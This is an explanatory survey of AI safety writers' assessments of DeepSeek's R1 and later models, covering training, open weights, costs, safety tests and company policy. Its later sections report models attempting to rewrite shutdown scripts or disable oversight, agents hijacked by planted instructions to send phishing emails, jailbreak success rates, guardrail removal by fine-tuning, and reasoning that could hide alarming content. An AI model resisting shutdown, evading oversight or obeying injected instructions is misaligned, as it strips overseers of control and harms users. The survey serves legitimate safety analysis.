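# How AI safety writers judged DeepSeek after the release of R1

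## DeepSeek, R1 and the writers who judged it

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI was then selling. R1 was available for a small fraction of o1's price, and anyone could download it. The release started an argument in the AI safety community, the researchers and writers who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They asked whether DeepSeek had any plan for safety, whether it was typical of China, and what the United States should do.

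### The company and its releases

Liang Wenfeng runs DeepSeek, and money from the hedge fund has let him run it in an unusual way. Kevin Xu, an investor who once worked at GitHub, described the company in an interview for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* (2025) as closer to a university laboratory than a start-up. It was under no pressure to make money, had owned a data centre since about 2019, and was staffed by young engineers from Chinese universities. Liang had tried to raise venture capital and failed. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, thought Liang believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, more than the head of any other Chinese AI lab did. DeepSeek's stated mission is to build AGI and publish it for everyone to use.

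DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose language model that followed several others it had published in 2024, including V2. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison noted that V3's files were online before DeepSeek had announced the model. DeepSeek announced it on December 26, 2024, when most of the Western AI world was on holiday, as Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), only 37 billion are active for any one token, a word or piece of a word, which keeps the model cheap to run.

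R1 followed on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had picked the date to hurt American firms. Xu pointed out that the day after Christmas and inauguration day were about the worst release dates for a company seeking attention in the West. The wider reaction came about a week later, when DeepSeek's chatbot app reached the top of Apple's US download chart and, on January 27, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17%.

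The Center for AI Safety (2025), in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, rejected one explanation for the fall, that DeepSeek had managed with few chips and so the world would need fewer of them. Getting from V3 to R1 had taken little computing power, but only because DeepSeek already had V3. Training reasoning models further and letting them reason for longer would both improve them, and both use more chips.

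R1 didn't stay in front for long either. The newsletter followed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. R1 got 9.4%, the best result of any public system when it came out. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13% on January 31, and three days later its Deep Research tool, which could browse the web, reached 26.5%. At the end of the year, in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that DeepSeek had been about eight months behind the American labs all along. He thought R1 had arrived at the ideal time for a quick follower, before anyone had scaled reasoning models up. The *‘DeepSeek’ directory* on Gwern's personal website lists DeepSeek's later models: an updated R1, V3.1, V3.2 and, in 2026, a preview of V4. None had the impact of the original R1.

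### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained from V3's base model, which is V3 before the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

R1-Zero had reinforcement learning and nothing else. The model received a question in mathematics, coding, science or logic and wrote 16 answers to it. A program then scored every answer on two things. It checked whether the result was correct, by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code against test cases. It also checked the format, meaning whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The algorithm next compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

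$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at each step. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. The correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

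DeepSeek did not grade the model's reasoning. It also did not use a second neural network as the judge at this stage, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a judge's flaws, a problem known as reward hacking. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its own work. The researchers called one such passage an "aha moment". Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), was less surprised, reasoning that the usual problem-solving tricks appear throughout the text that the base model learned from, so rewarding correct answers ought to bring them out.

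R1-Zero was unpleasant to read, though. It mixed English with Chinese and was weak at writing and general questions. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek kept this reward even though it made the model slightly worse at its tasks. Next, it did ordinary training on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning with correct answers, and the rest covered things like writing, translation and factual questions.

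DeepSeek then ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Rules cannot score those qualities, so DeepSeek had to use neural networks after all. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes the late use of such rewards to their fragility, since they become workable once the earlier stages have made the reasoning solid. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness network on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and used it to score the model's whole output, including the reasoning. The helpfulness network scored only the final answer. DeepSeek applied these rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. So R1 did have safety training, but in its reinforcement learning that training came late and was brief.

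### Open weights and visible reasoning

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone could run and modify the model. The MIT licence places almost no conditions on use. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on examples from R1's pipeline. Several of them can run on a good laptop.

DeepSeek can filter what appears on its own website, but because the model's weights are open, people can run copies that the company can't control or take back. When users asked about Tiananmen Square, the official chatbot would start to answer and then delete what it had written, while Mowshowitz cited a locally run copy that answered reasonably and without censorship. He concluded that most of the censorship came from a layer on top of the model. That may not be true of every version, since another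 tester got plenty of refusals from three of the smaller models.

R1 also shows its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI kept o1's hidden. Mowshowitz preferred reading R1's chain of thought to reading its answers, because he could see what the model had missed and write a better prompt. The friendly first-person voice is partly a product decision. Guo and colleagues had people and another model rewrite the sample reasoning in a conversational style because users found it more engaging, though they acknowledge that this style may "elicit unwarranted trust".

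### What R1 and V3 cost

Much of the excitement was about money, and people confused the price customers paid to use R1 with the amount DeepSeek spent to train V3.

OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens of input to o1 and $60 per million tokens of output. R1 cost about $0.55 and $2.19, or roughly 27 times less. Mowshowitz first suggested that the real gap was nearer ten times, because R1's customers also pay for the chain of thought, but a reader pointed out in the comments that OpenAI bills for o1's hidden reasoning too, so the larger ratio stands. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model writes. On PlanBench, a test of planning, R1 was 21 times cheaper than the earlier o1-preview, but it cost a little over half as much as the smaller o1-mini. Claude Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic without R1's long reasoning, did badly on the test but cost about a fifth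 as much as R1 despite its higher price per token, presumably because it wrote far less.

The famous training figure of $5.5 million, often rounded up to $6 million, is for V3. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips, which were made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, giving $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s rather than rented chips, with software closely fitted to the hardware. Mowshowitz argued that anyone wanting to repeat this would have to own such a cluster and pay for the engineering. The figure is probably honest, but many people that January mistakenly compared it with OpenAI's entire budget of billions.

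Turning V3 into R1 cost much less than training V3. DeepSeek gave no figure in January 2025, and Mowshowitz accepted an estimate of $2–3 million from the AI model Claude. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues put it at 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000, for the computing alone. Claude's estimate was about seven to ten times too high, but the lower figure strengthens Mowshowitz's point that once a good base model is public, a great many people can afford to turn it into a reasoning model.

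### The writers

Mowshowitz wrote more about DeepSeek than anyone else in the AI safety community. He publishes a long newsletter on Substack and reposts it on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since well before chatbots, and where readers reply to his posts. His DeepSeek posts began on December 31, 2024 with *DeepSeek v3*, which praised the model's efficiency and already called for cooperation with China, and continued through R1 and its successors to a post on V3.2 in December 2025. He thinks AI could well kill everyone, but he was also an enthusiastic user of R1. He credited DeepSeek for describing the methods it had tried without success, and wished more labs would do the same.

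The Center for AI Safety is an American nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and its newsletter is for readers without a technical background. Transformer, edited by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, covers the politics of AI. ChinaTalk and Interconnects are not safety publications, but safety writers rely on outlets like them for facts about Chinese companies and training costs.

These writers often disagreed. Within days of R1's release, Hendrycks wrote that China had "roughly caught up", and Mowshowitz replied that it had not, since R1 was still slightly weaker than o1. They agreed, though, that a strategy depending on a lasting American lead was fragile. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous admirer of DeepSeek whom Mowshowitz often quotes, thought the company could match o3, OpenAI's next model, within a month if it had the chips. Mowshowitz doubted it would be that simple.

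DeepSeek's own test results partly support both Hendrycks and Mowshowitz. "Caught up" was a fair description of R1 in mathematics and programming contests, but not in knowledge. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and the two were almost level in competitive programming. R1 scored lower than o1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%), and on SimpleQA, which tests plain factual knowledge (30.1% to 47.0%).

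### Three meanings of "safe"

Some of the disagreement over whether DeepSeek is safe comes from running three questions together.

A model resists misuse through guardrails, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Testers can measure how well these work by sending the model such requests and counting how often it complies. Guo and colleagues admit that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around guardrails, can draw dangerous material out of R1, including plans for making explosives. R1's resistance to misuse can also differ between DeepSeek's app and a downloaded copy, which lacks the company's extra filters.

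The evidence on whether DeepSeek looks for and manages risks is what it does and publishes: whether it checks a model for dangerous abilities before release, reports the results, and has thought about what to do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. Mowshowitz was judging this when he called DeepSeek "an irresponsible lab" in December 2025. The refusal rate doesn't show how well a company manages risks, because someone may quickly jailbreak a careful company's model, and a company that has never considered serious dangers can still copy a standard recipe for refusals.

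Whether releasing such a model makes the world more dangerous depends on what the model can do, what people could already do without it, and how rival companies and governments react. Guardrails matter much less, because anyone who has the weights can remove the guardrails with further training. In January 2025 Mowshowitz thought that R1 meaningfully raised the risk of a catastrophe, but guessed that society would probably muddle through. He worried far more about a company that meant to keep publishing its models all the way to AGI. The Center for AI Safety raised a more immediate problem. Google had caught government-backed hackers using Gemini and closed accounts linked to misuse, but someone running a downloaded copy of R1 doesn't need an account that DeepSeek could close.

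## What the writers found unsafe about R1 and DeepSeek's plans

Zvi Mowshowitz used R1 for a large share of his AI queries in January 2025, but he also thought DeepSeek's course made it more likely that everyone would die. He worried about where the company was heading, what its training left out, and what people can do with a model once its weights are public. He said very little about what R1 would tell a user who asked for something dangerous. Headlines were mostly about whether R1 refused such requests, because outside testers could measure refusals more easily than the things that worried him.

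### A goal without a known plan

DeepSeek had said it meant to build AGI and publish it. Mowshowitz believed the company, and asked how it intended to make this end well. "As far as we can tell, they don't," he wrote. "The plan is Yolo" ("you only live once", slang for taking a reckless chance).

Mowshowitz's evidence was mostly the lack of any known answer from DeepSeek when Stephen McAleer of OpenAI publicly asked whether it had any safety researchers. Another commentator replied with a link to Tom Lehrer's song about Wernher von Braun, in which the rocket engineer sends the rockets up and leaves it to another department to care where they come down. Many other people swore at McAleer for asking or insisted that openness was all the safety plan anyone needed, but nothing suggests that they spoke for the company.

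A poster known as Ate-a-Pi wrote of having spoken to someone who had interned at DeepSeek "and had to explain the concept of 'AI doomer'", a nickname for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. This is hearsay from an unnamed person, and the wording is ambiguous. The intern may have had to explain the term to colleagues, or Ate-a-Pi may have had to explain it to the intern, in which case the story shows only that one intern hadn't heard of it.

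In September 2025, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark (2025), told a congressional committee in *Questions for the Record* that DeepSeek still had no published policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities.

DeepSeek might never carry out its mission of releasing an AGI that anyone can run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk that companies often give up open weights once they need to make a profit. DeepSeek faced less of that pressure than most, and it was still publishing weights in 2026. Mowshowitz thought the Chinese Communist Party would eventually object because an open AGI would threaten its control, but he guessed that the Party hadn't understood this yet. Commercial pressure or the Party's objections could stop DeepSeek from releasing an AGI, but neither is a plan for making one safe.

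### The missing honesty training

AI developers often say an assistant should be helpful, harmless and honest. Mowshowitz noticed that DeepSeek's paper described reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness but not for honesty, and he expected the omission to cause trouble.

An answer can look useful and contain nothing dangerous while citing a source that doesn't exist. DeepSeek's rewards for correctness penalised wrong answers in mathematics and programming, where a program could check the result, but they could not do this for most of what people ask a chatbot.

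With a single model, users can catch some of the falsehoods. Mowshowitz thought the problem would grow with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help build better ones. R1's training already included a small part of this loop. DeepSeek had an intermediate model write out reasoning, kept the examples that reached correct answers, and trained on them. Mowshowitz quoted a commentator, Arthur B., who said that a better model writes better examples, which then train an even better model.

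The model might also grade answers in subjects that have no answer key. If it tends to bluff, it will write examples that bluff and may give them good marks, and its successor will learn from them. People could check its work, but Mowshowitz saw no natural place for human checks in the process, so a company that insisted on them would fall behind one that didn't. He also doubted that helpfulness and harmlessness, as DeepSeek trained them, would hold up in unfamiliar situations or survive many rounds of models training their successors. DeepSeek scored each output against a target, but he wanted developers to ask what kind of model they would get by rewarding that output.

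The nearest thing to a plan came from Teortaxes, an admirer of DeepSeek, who suggested that the company next train two models together, one setting problems and the other solving them. Zack Davis, another commentator, asked what taking people out of the training loop would mean for safety, and whether anyone had an alignment plan. Teortaxes replied that both models should get rewards for being "very nice", after which it would be "mostly smooth sailing", then conceded that it might be harder than that. Mowshowitz laughed and agreed that it would be harder.

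Mowshowitz worried about using the same training recipe on much stronger models. He gave no measurement of R1's honesty, and a gap in a paper is weak evidence about a model's behaviour, so none of this shows that R1 lies more than o1 does.

### The argument against open weights

Mowshowitz had made his case against open weights many times before R1. What R1 added was the third of these premises:

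1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. Anyone who has the weights can strip out the guardrails, and doing so is easy.
3. Anyone who has a base model can cheaply turn it into a reasoning model.
4. Among all the people who can download a model, some will use it for terrorism or fraud, or tell it to improve itself or seize power, perhaps only as a joke.

A company that publishes a base model is therefore also permanently giving everyone the means to make a reasoning model from it without safeguards. If that reasoning model would be dangerous, the company shouldn't publish the base model, however safe it seems in tests.

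DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and anyone who downloaded V3 got the benefit of that spending for free. Mowshowitz accepted Claude's estimate that turning V3 into R1 cost another $2–3 million, between a third and a little over half of what V3 cost. He guessed that doing the same to a model like Claude Sonnet would cost $4–6 million, or possibly twice that. Plenty of companies and some criminals could afford even $12 million. DeepSeek later put the added cost of R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3.

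Building a model like R1 takes more than money. The commentator 1a3orn noted that DeepSeek's paper included almost nothing about the tasks and checking programs it used in reinforcement learning, and a newcomer would have to build those. Mowshowitz allowed for this by looking a year or two ahead. He also pointed out that anyone trying would have R1 to help.

Mowshowitz conceded that R1 was too weak to do the worst things on his list. He called this the only known defence, and it gets weaker with every release. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier, so his concession about R1 doesn't necessarily apply to V4.

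Defenders of openness make the serious counterargument that keeping models closed concentrates power. If a few companies or governments hold all the best models, everyone else depends on their goodwill. R1 is a small example in their favour, since a downloaded copy will discuss Tiananmen Square when DeepSeek's website won't. Some defenders also argue that well-meaning people with AI can hold off malicious ones.

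Mowshowitz thought that this last hope depended on the well-meaning side having much better models or far more computing power, being willing to use them, and keeping the lead indefinitely. He also thought that spreading power around helps people only while people are the most capable actors. He expected that once AI systems were more capable, competing owners would be pressured to hand over more and more decisions to them, and those who held back would lose. Amodei doubted that open weights spread power at all. He asked whether a flash drive with a model on it would help the citizen of an autocracy if the government had the biggest computing clusters.

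Much of this depends on whether AI will soon become more capable than people. Someone who expects models to remain useful tools can accept all four of Mowshowitz's premises and still decide that the benefits of openness are worth some fraud and hacking.

### What the outside tests found

The networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known test on January 31, 2025. The researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours, and ran a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks. It succeeded against R1 all 50 times. Its success rate was 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview, as Fortune (2025) reported, and 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

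Other American models did almost as badly as R1. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives a failure rate of 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has open weights. That is 48 of 50 prompts, two fewer than R1, and the difference is too small to rank the models. CX Today noted that R1 also hadn't done considerably worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model. Cisco's researchers suspected that DeepSeek's small training budget had made R1 less safe. Llama's result makes that doubtful, because Meta wasn't short of money.

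*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, examined whether guardrails survive further training. It called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed", and found the same for GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The last three models are closed, but their owners let customers fine-tune them, or train them further on their own examples. The R1 tested was one of the smaller versions, which DeepSeek had built on Llama.

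This supports Mowshowitz's premise about guardrails better than Cisco's test does, though it also shows that keeping the weights private isn't enough. OpenAI can at least screen customers' training examples or stop offering fine-tuning, which DeepSeek can't do for downloaded copies of R1.

Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. In a February 2025 interview, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse on this than basically any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He said he didn't think current models were literally dangerous in this way, though they might be later that year or the next.

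Some Chinese commentators objected to this. One WeChat account, translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto*, accused Amodei of astonishing double standards. Another agreed that safety mattered but warned of people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Amodei did have an interest, since he runs a competitor and argued in the same interview for tighter export controls on China. That is a reason to want the numbers, which he didn't give.

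In September, Clark gave test results for R1-0528, the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025. Anthropic had asked it 24 expert-level questions about turning biology into weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Claude therefore refused roughly three times as often, which is a large difference but smaller than Amodei's remark suggests. The Claude models refused only about half the questions, although Representative Haley Stevens had told Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. Clark also wrote that DeepSeek's R1 models had no abilities that would create materially new risks to national security, which fits what Mowshowitz had conceded in January.

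CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported the widest gap between R1 and American models in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

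The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented all this as proof that "American AI dominates". Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, objected to one of CAISI's scores for DeepSeek, but that score was for software engineering and does not affect the safety results.

It matters more that all the DeepSeek models CAISI compared had open weights, while three of the four American ones, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4, were closed. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights, but NIST gave a single figure of 8% for the American models, which doesn't show how gpt-oss did by itself.

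### A gap between countries, or a problem with open models?

Chinese models vary in how well they resist misuse, so the problem is not Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most malicious hacking requests even when testers used a public jailbreak. It seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused to develop a working software exploit. The comparison favored the American models, because CAISI tested them with their makers' extra filters on and tested GLM-5.2 without any.

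DeepSeek doesn't seem to have improved. In *Security Stress Test*, Pelrine reported that attackers with little skill got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak already public for the previous model still worked.

The tests therefore show a gap between companies rather than between countries. Three sets of testers independently found that R1 and its successors refused much less often than the best closed American models. But Llama, from an American company, did almost as badly at 96%, and GLM-5.2, from a Chinese company, did better. Single-attempt scores may also make the leading models look safer than they are. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that closed frontier models give way under repeated attempts, and that the ranking then changes.

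The risk that someone will remove an open model's guardrails doesn't depend on the country it comes from. CAISI warns in its report on GLM-5.2 that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. Better refusals would make R1 safer for ordinary users and deter lazy attackers, but they would do little to address Mowshowitz's main objection, which assumes that somebody will remove the guardrails.

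### Reading the chain of thought

Even R1's critics liked its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz found it normal and human, and was surprised at how comfortable he felt with it. Visible reasoning is also useful for safety, because people can read a model's plans if the model works them out in plain language. Davis had this in mind when he asked whether a "faithful" chain of thought, one that reflects what actually leads the model to its answer, might make alignment easy.

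People who gave R1 more unusual prompts got reasoning that read as scheming or paranoid. Mowshowitz found this unsurprising, because DeepSeek had rewarded good answers and put few limits on the reasoning, and the human writing that the model learned from is full of scheming.

R1-Zero, R1's precursor, mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, which made it harder to read. Nobody had asked for this, but mixed reasoning earned as much reward as readable reasoning. The worry is that much longer training of this kind could lead a model to reason in a shorthand that gets the right answers but that no person can follow.

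A mild form of this may appear in how reasoning models use ordinary words. The researcher John Schulman noticed that R1 and o1-preview both often used "wait" and "alternatively" when checking their work. Mowshowitz thought this happened because a model will settle on whatever words work and keep using them if nobody trains its reasoning for human readers.

DeepSeek's remedy, the language-consistency reward, slightly reduced R1's performance, so a company that cared only about test scores would have a reason to leave it out. The remedy also didn't work completely. Mowshowitz saw R1 lapse briefly into Chinese while it struggled with a game theory puzzle.

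R1-Zero's reasoning mixes languages, but someone who knows both can still follow it. Readable reasoning may not be faithful, however, and no language reward can fix that. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward covered the chain of thought too, so R1 could have earned it by leaving alarming passages out of its written reasoning, even if whatever would have produced them still influenced the answer.

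## Whether DeepSeek is evidence of a lax Chinese safety culture

DeepSeek is one of China's leading AI companies, so someone who thinks it neglects safety might easily conclude that Chinese AI companies in general do too. Shakeel Hashim came close to this conclusion in *The problem with DeepSeek*, which he wrote for Transformer in December 2025. He thought DeepSeek's silence about safety testing raised doubts about whether China takes AI safety as seriously as some people say.

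A safety culture is how an organisation or country habitually looks for, tests for, reports and acts on risks. One company is good evidence about a country's habits only if it is typical, and DeepSeek is unusual. A hedge fund financed it, it had little pressure to sell anything, and its founder may have shaped its habits more than China did.

### What DeepSeek tested and reported

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, again with open weights, and said it performed about as well as GPT-5. Mowshowitz read the accompanying paper and found no mention of safety testing, not even an explanation of why DeepSeek thought it unnecessary. He wrote that he had known DeepSeek was an irresponsible lab, but not to this degree.

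Hashim found no mention of such tests either. He added that DeepSeek might have run some without publishing the results, but outsiders could not check. He thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous but that some later model would be dangerous, and that a company that publishes weights has to find this out before release. He gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered after its release could produce child sexual abuse material. Copies still circulated widely after the official version was removed.

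DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Its model card, a short document describing the model, covers V4's design, licence, intended uses and training data, and includes several paragraphs on privacy, but does not mention tests for dangerous abilities (DeepSeek, 2026).

In 2026, visitors to DeepSeek's Hangzhou office asked whether the company did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The staff said no, according to *Notes on DeepSeek*, an account of the visit. They were "not at all concerned" about AI taking over and kept bringing up job losses instead.

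This account needs some caution. It first appeared on Twitter. One news aggregator credits it to Niko McCarty, while Gwern lists the author as anonymous. The text survives on Hacker News, a technology forum, because a commenter pasted it there after the original poster deleted it. The deletion may mean nothing, but nobody now clearly vouches for the story. In addition, the visitors met the heads of data and infrastructure, who might not know about every test their colleagues run.

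If the account is accurate, the staff's lack of worry didn't come from ignorance, since they said they read Gwern and listened to Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews many AI researchers. This fits poorly with the earlier rumour that an intern had to explain what an "AI doomer" was.

DeepSeek has done some safety testing. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, to which Guo and colleagues had added a safety evaluation. They tested R1 on safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. They rated the model moderately safe on its own, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with DeepSeek's filters. They reported more safety testing than DeepSeek did with V3.2 three months later. But R1's weights had been public for eight months when the evaluation was published, so anyone deciding in January whether to download the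 model did not have the results.

Liang's priorities are harder to establish. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* gives selected answers from a 2026 meeting with investors, which Liang has not confirmed. In it, Liang mainly wants the next model to help DeepSeek build the one after it faster, which is the self-improvement loop that worried Mowshowitz. Liang also treats hallucination, when a model makes things up, as a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but that "isn't a priority". Safety doesn't come up, though the investors asked the questions, mostly about technology and money.

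### What DeepSeek promised

In December 2024, a month before R1, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Mowshowitz called this the first positive sign from DeepSeek, however small.

The companies promised to put a named leader in charge of safety, set risk baselines and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". They also promised to have red teams test models before each release or update, and to tell the public about potential risks through model documentation or other means.

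With V3.2, DeepSeek seems to have fallen short of the promises on this list. Hashim allowed that DeepSeek might have tested the model privately. If so, it could have kept its promise to test, but it would still have done little to keep its promise to inform the public. The visitors' account, if true, suggests that DeepSeek broke the promise to test as well.

In July 2025, the organisers published a first check on the promises, a website on how companies were carrying them out. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, counted summaries of 43 common practices there and found them rather generic, with little detail about what any single company did. The disclosures therefore show that somebody was following up on the pledge, but not whether DeepSeek had kept it.

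On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published the sort of policy whose absence Jack Clark had pointed out to Congress the year before. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, described it for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek will place a new model in one of three tiers:

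| Tier | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

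ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek also no longer treats approval to offer a model on its website as approval to publish the weights. Before it publishes a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service.

In Concordia AI's tests, ChinaTechNews reported, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The problem isn't unique to Chinese models, since OpenAI's o1 had also tried to switch off its oversight in some tests. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

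The policy is a real change from DeepSeek's silence with V3.2, and it deals with the open-weights problem directly. The refusals trained into a model do come with the weights, but FAR.AI had shown that further training easily removes them. Unless DeepSeek also tests its models after such training, it will underestimate what a determined user can get out of them.

The tiers also depend on what other companies have released rather than on a fixed level of danger. This makes some sense, because a model weaker than one anybody can already download adds little risk. But if a rival releases a dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could fall into the lowest tier just because the rival's came first. If the visitors were right that DeepSeek is content to stay about six months behind the American companies, the top tier may seldom apply.

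The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and teams such as safety, legal and product, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu doubted whether companies would follow rules they had written for themselves when safety conflicted with business. DeepSeek also took two years to publish a policy after promising in the 2024 commitments to set risk baselines.

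The first part of the argument mostly holds through late 2026. DeepSeek released increasingly capable models and told the public very little about their dangers. It is too early to know whether the new policy will change that.

### Whether other Chinese organisations do better

Posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have claimed that hardly anyone in China works on the extreme risks of AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found more work on these risks than the posts claimed.

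*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compared the Chinese pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Western companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both included red teaming and openness about what models can do, sometimes in identical words. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to define red lines for dangerous abilities and say what they would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese pledge put more weight on data security. Singer suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

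The pledge had the implicit backing of the industry ministry, which oversees the think tank that announced it. In 2019 and 2020, working groups from the same industry alliance drew up recommendations that later shaped Chinese regulations on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. A voluntary pledge in China may therefore shape later regulation.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025. Singer and colleagues thought its experts were genuinely worried about catastrophe. But the network mainly represented China abroad, and unlike its British and American counterparts, it didn't test models. They judged that the government backed it largely to gain a place in international discussions, and that economic growth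 remained the priority at home.

Some of the network's members do test models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework for managing severe risks with Concordia AI in July 2025. The lab also published an evaluation that used the framework to test 18 leading models for risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. DeepSeek's 2026 policy uses red-line categories from the framework's second version. At least some Chinese work on extreme risks has therefore influenced DeepSeek, which critics cite as proof that no such work exists.

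AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published later in 2025, was more sceptical. It called China's safety field "far less mature" than the American one and noted that the new association had no dedicated staff or budget. It also said DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a "second round" of the safety commitments.

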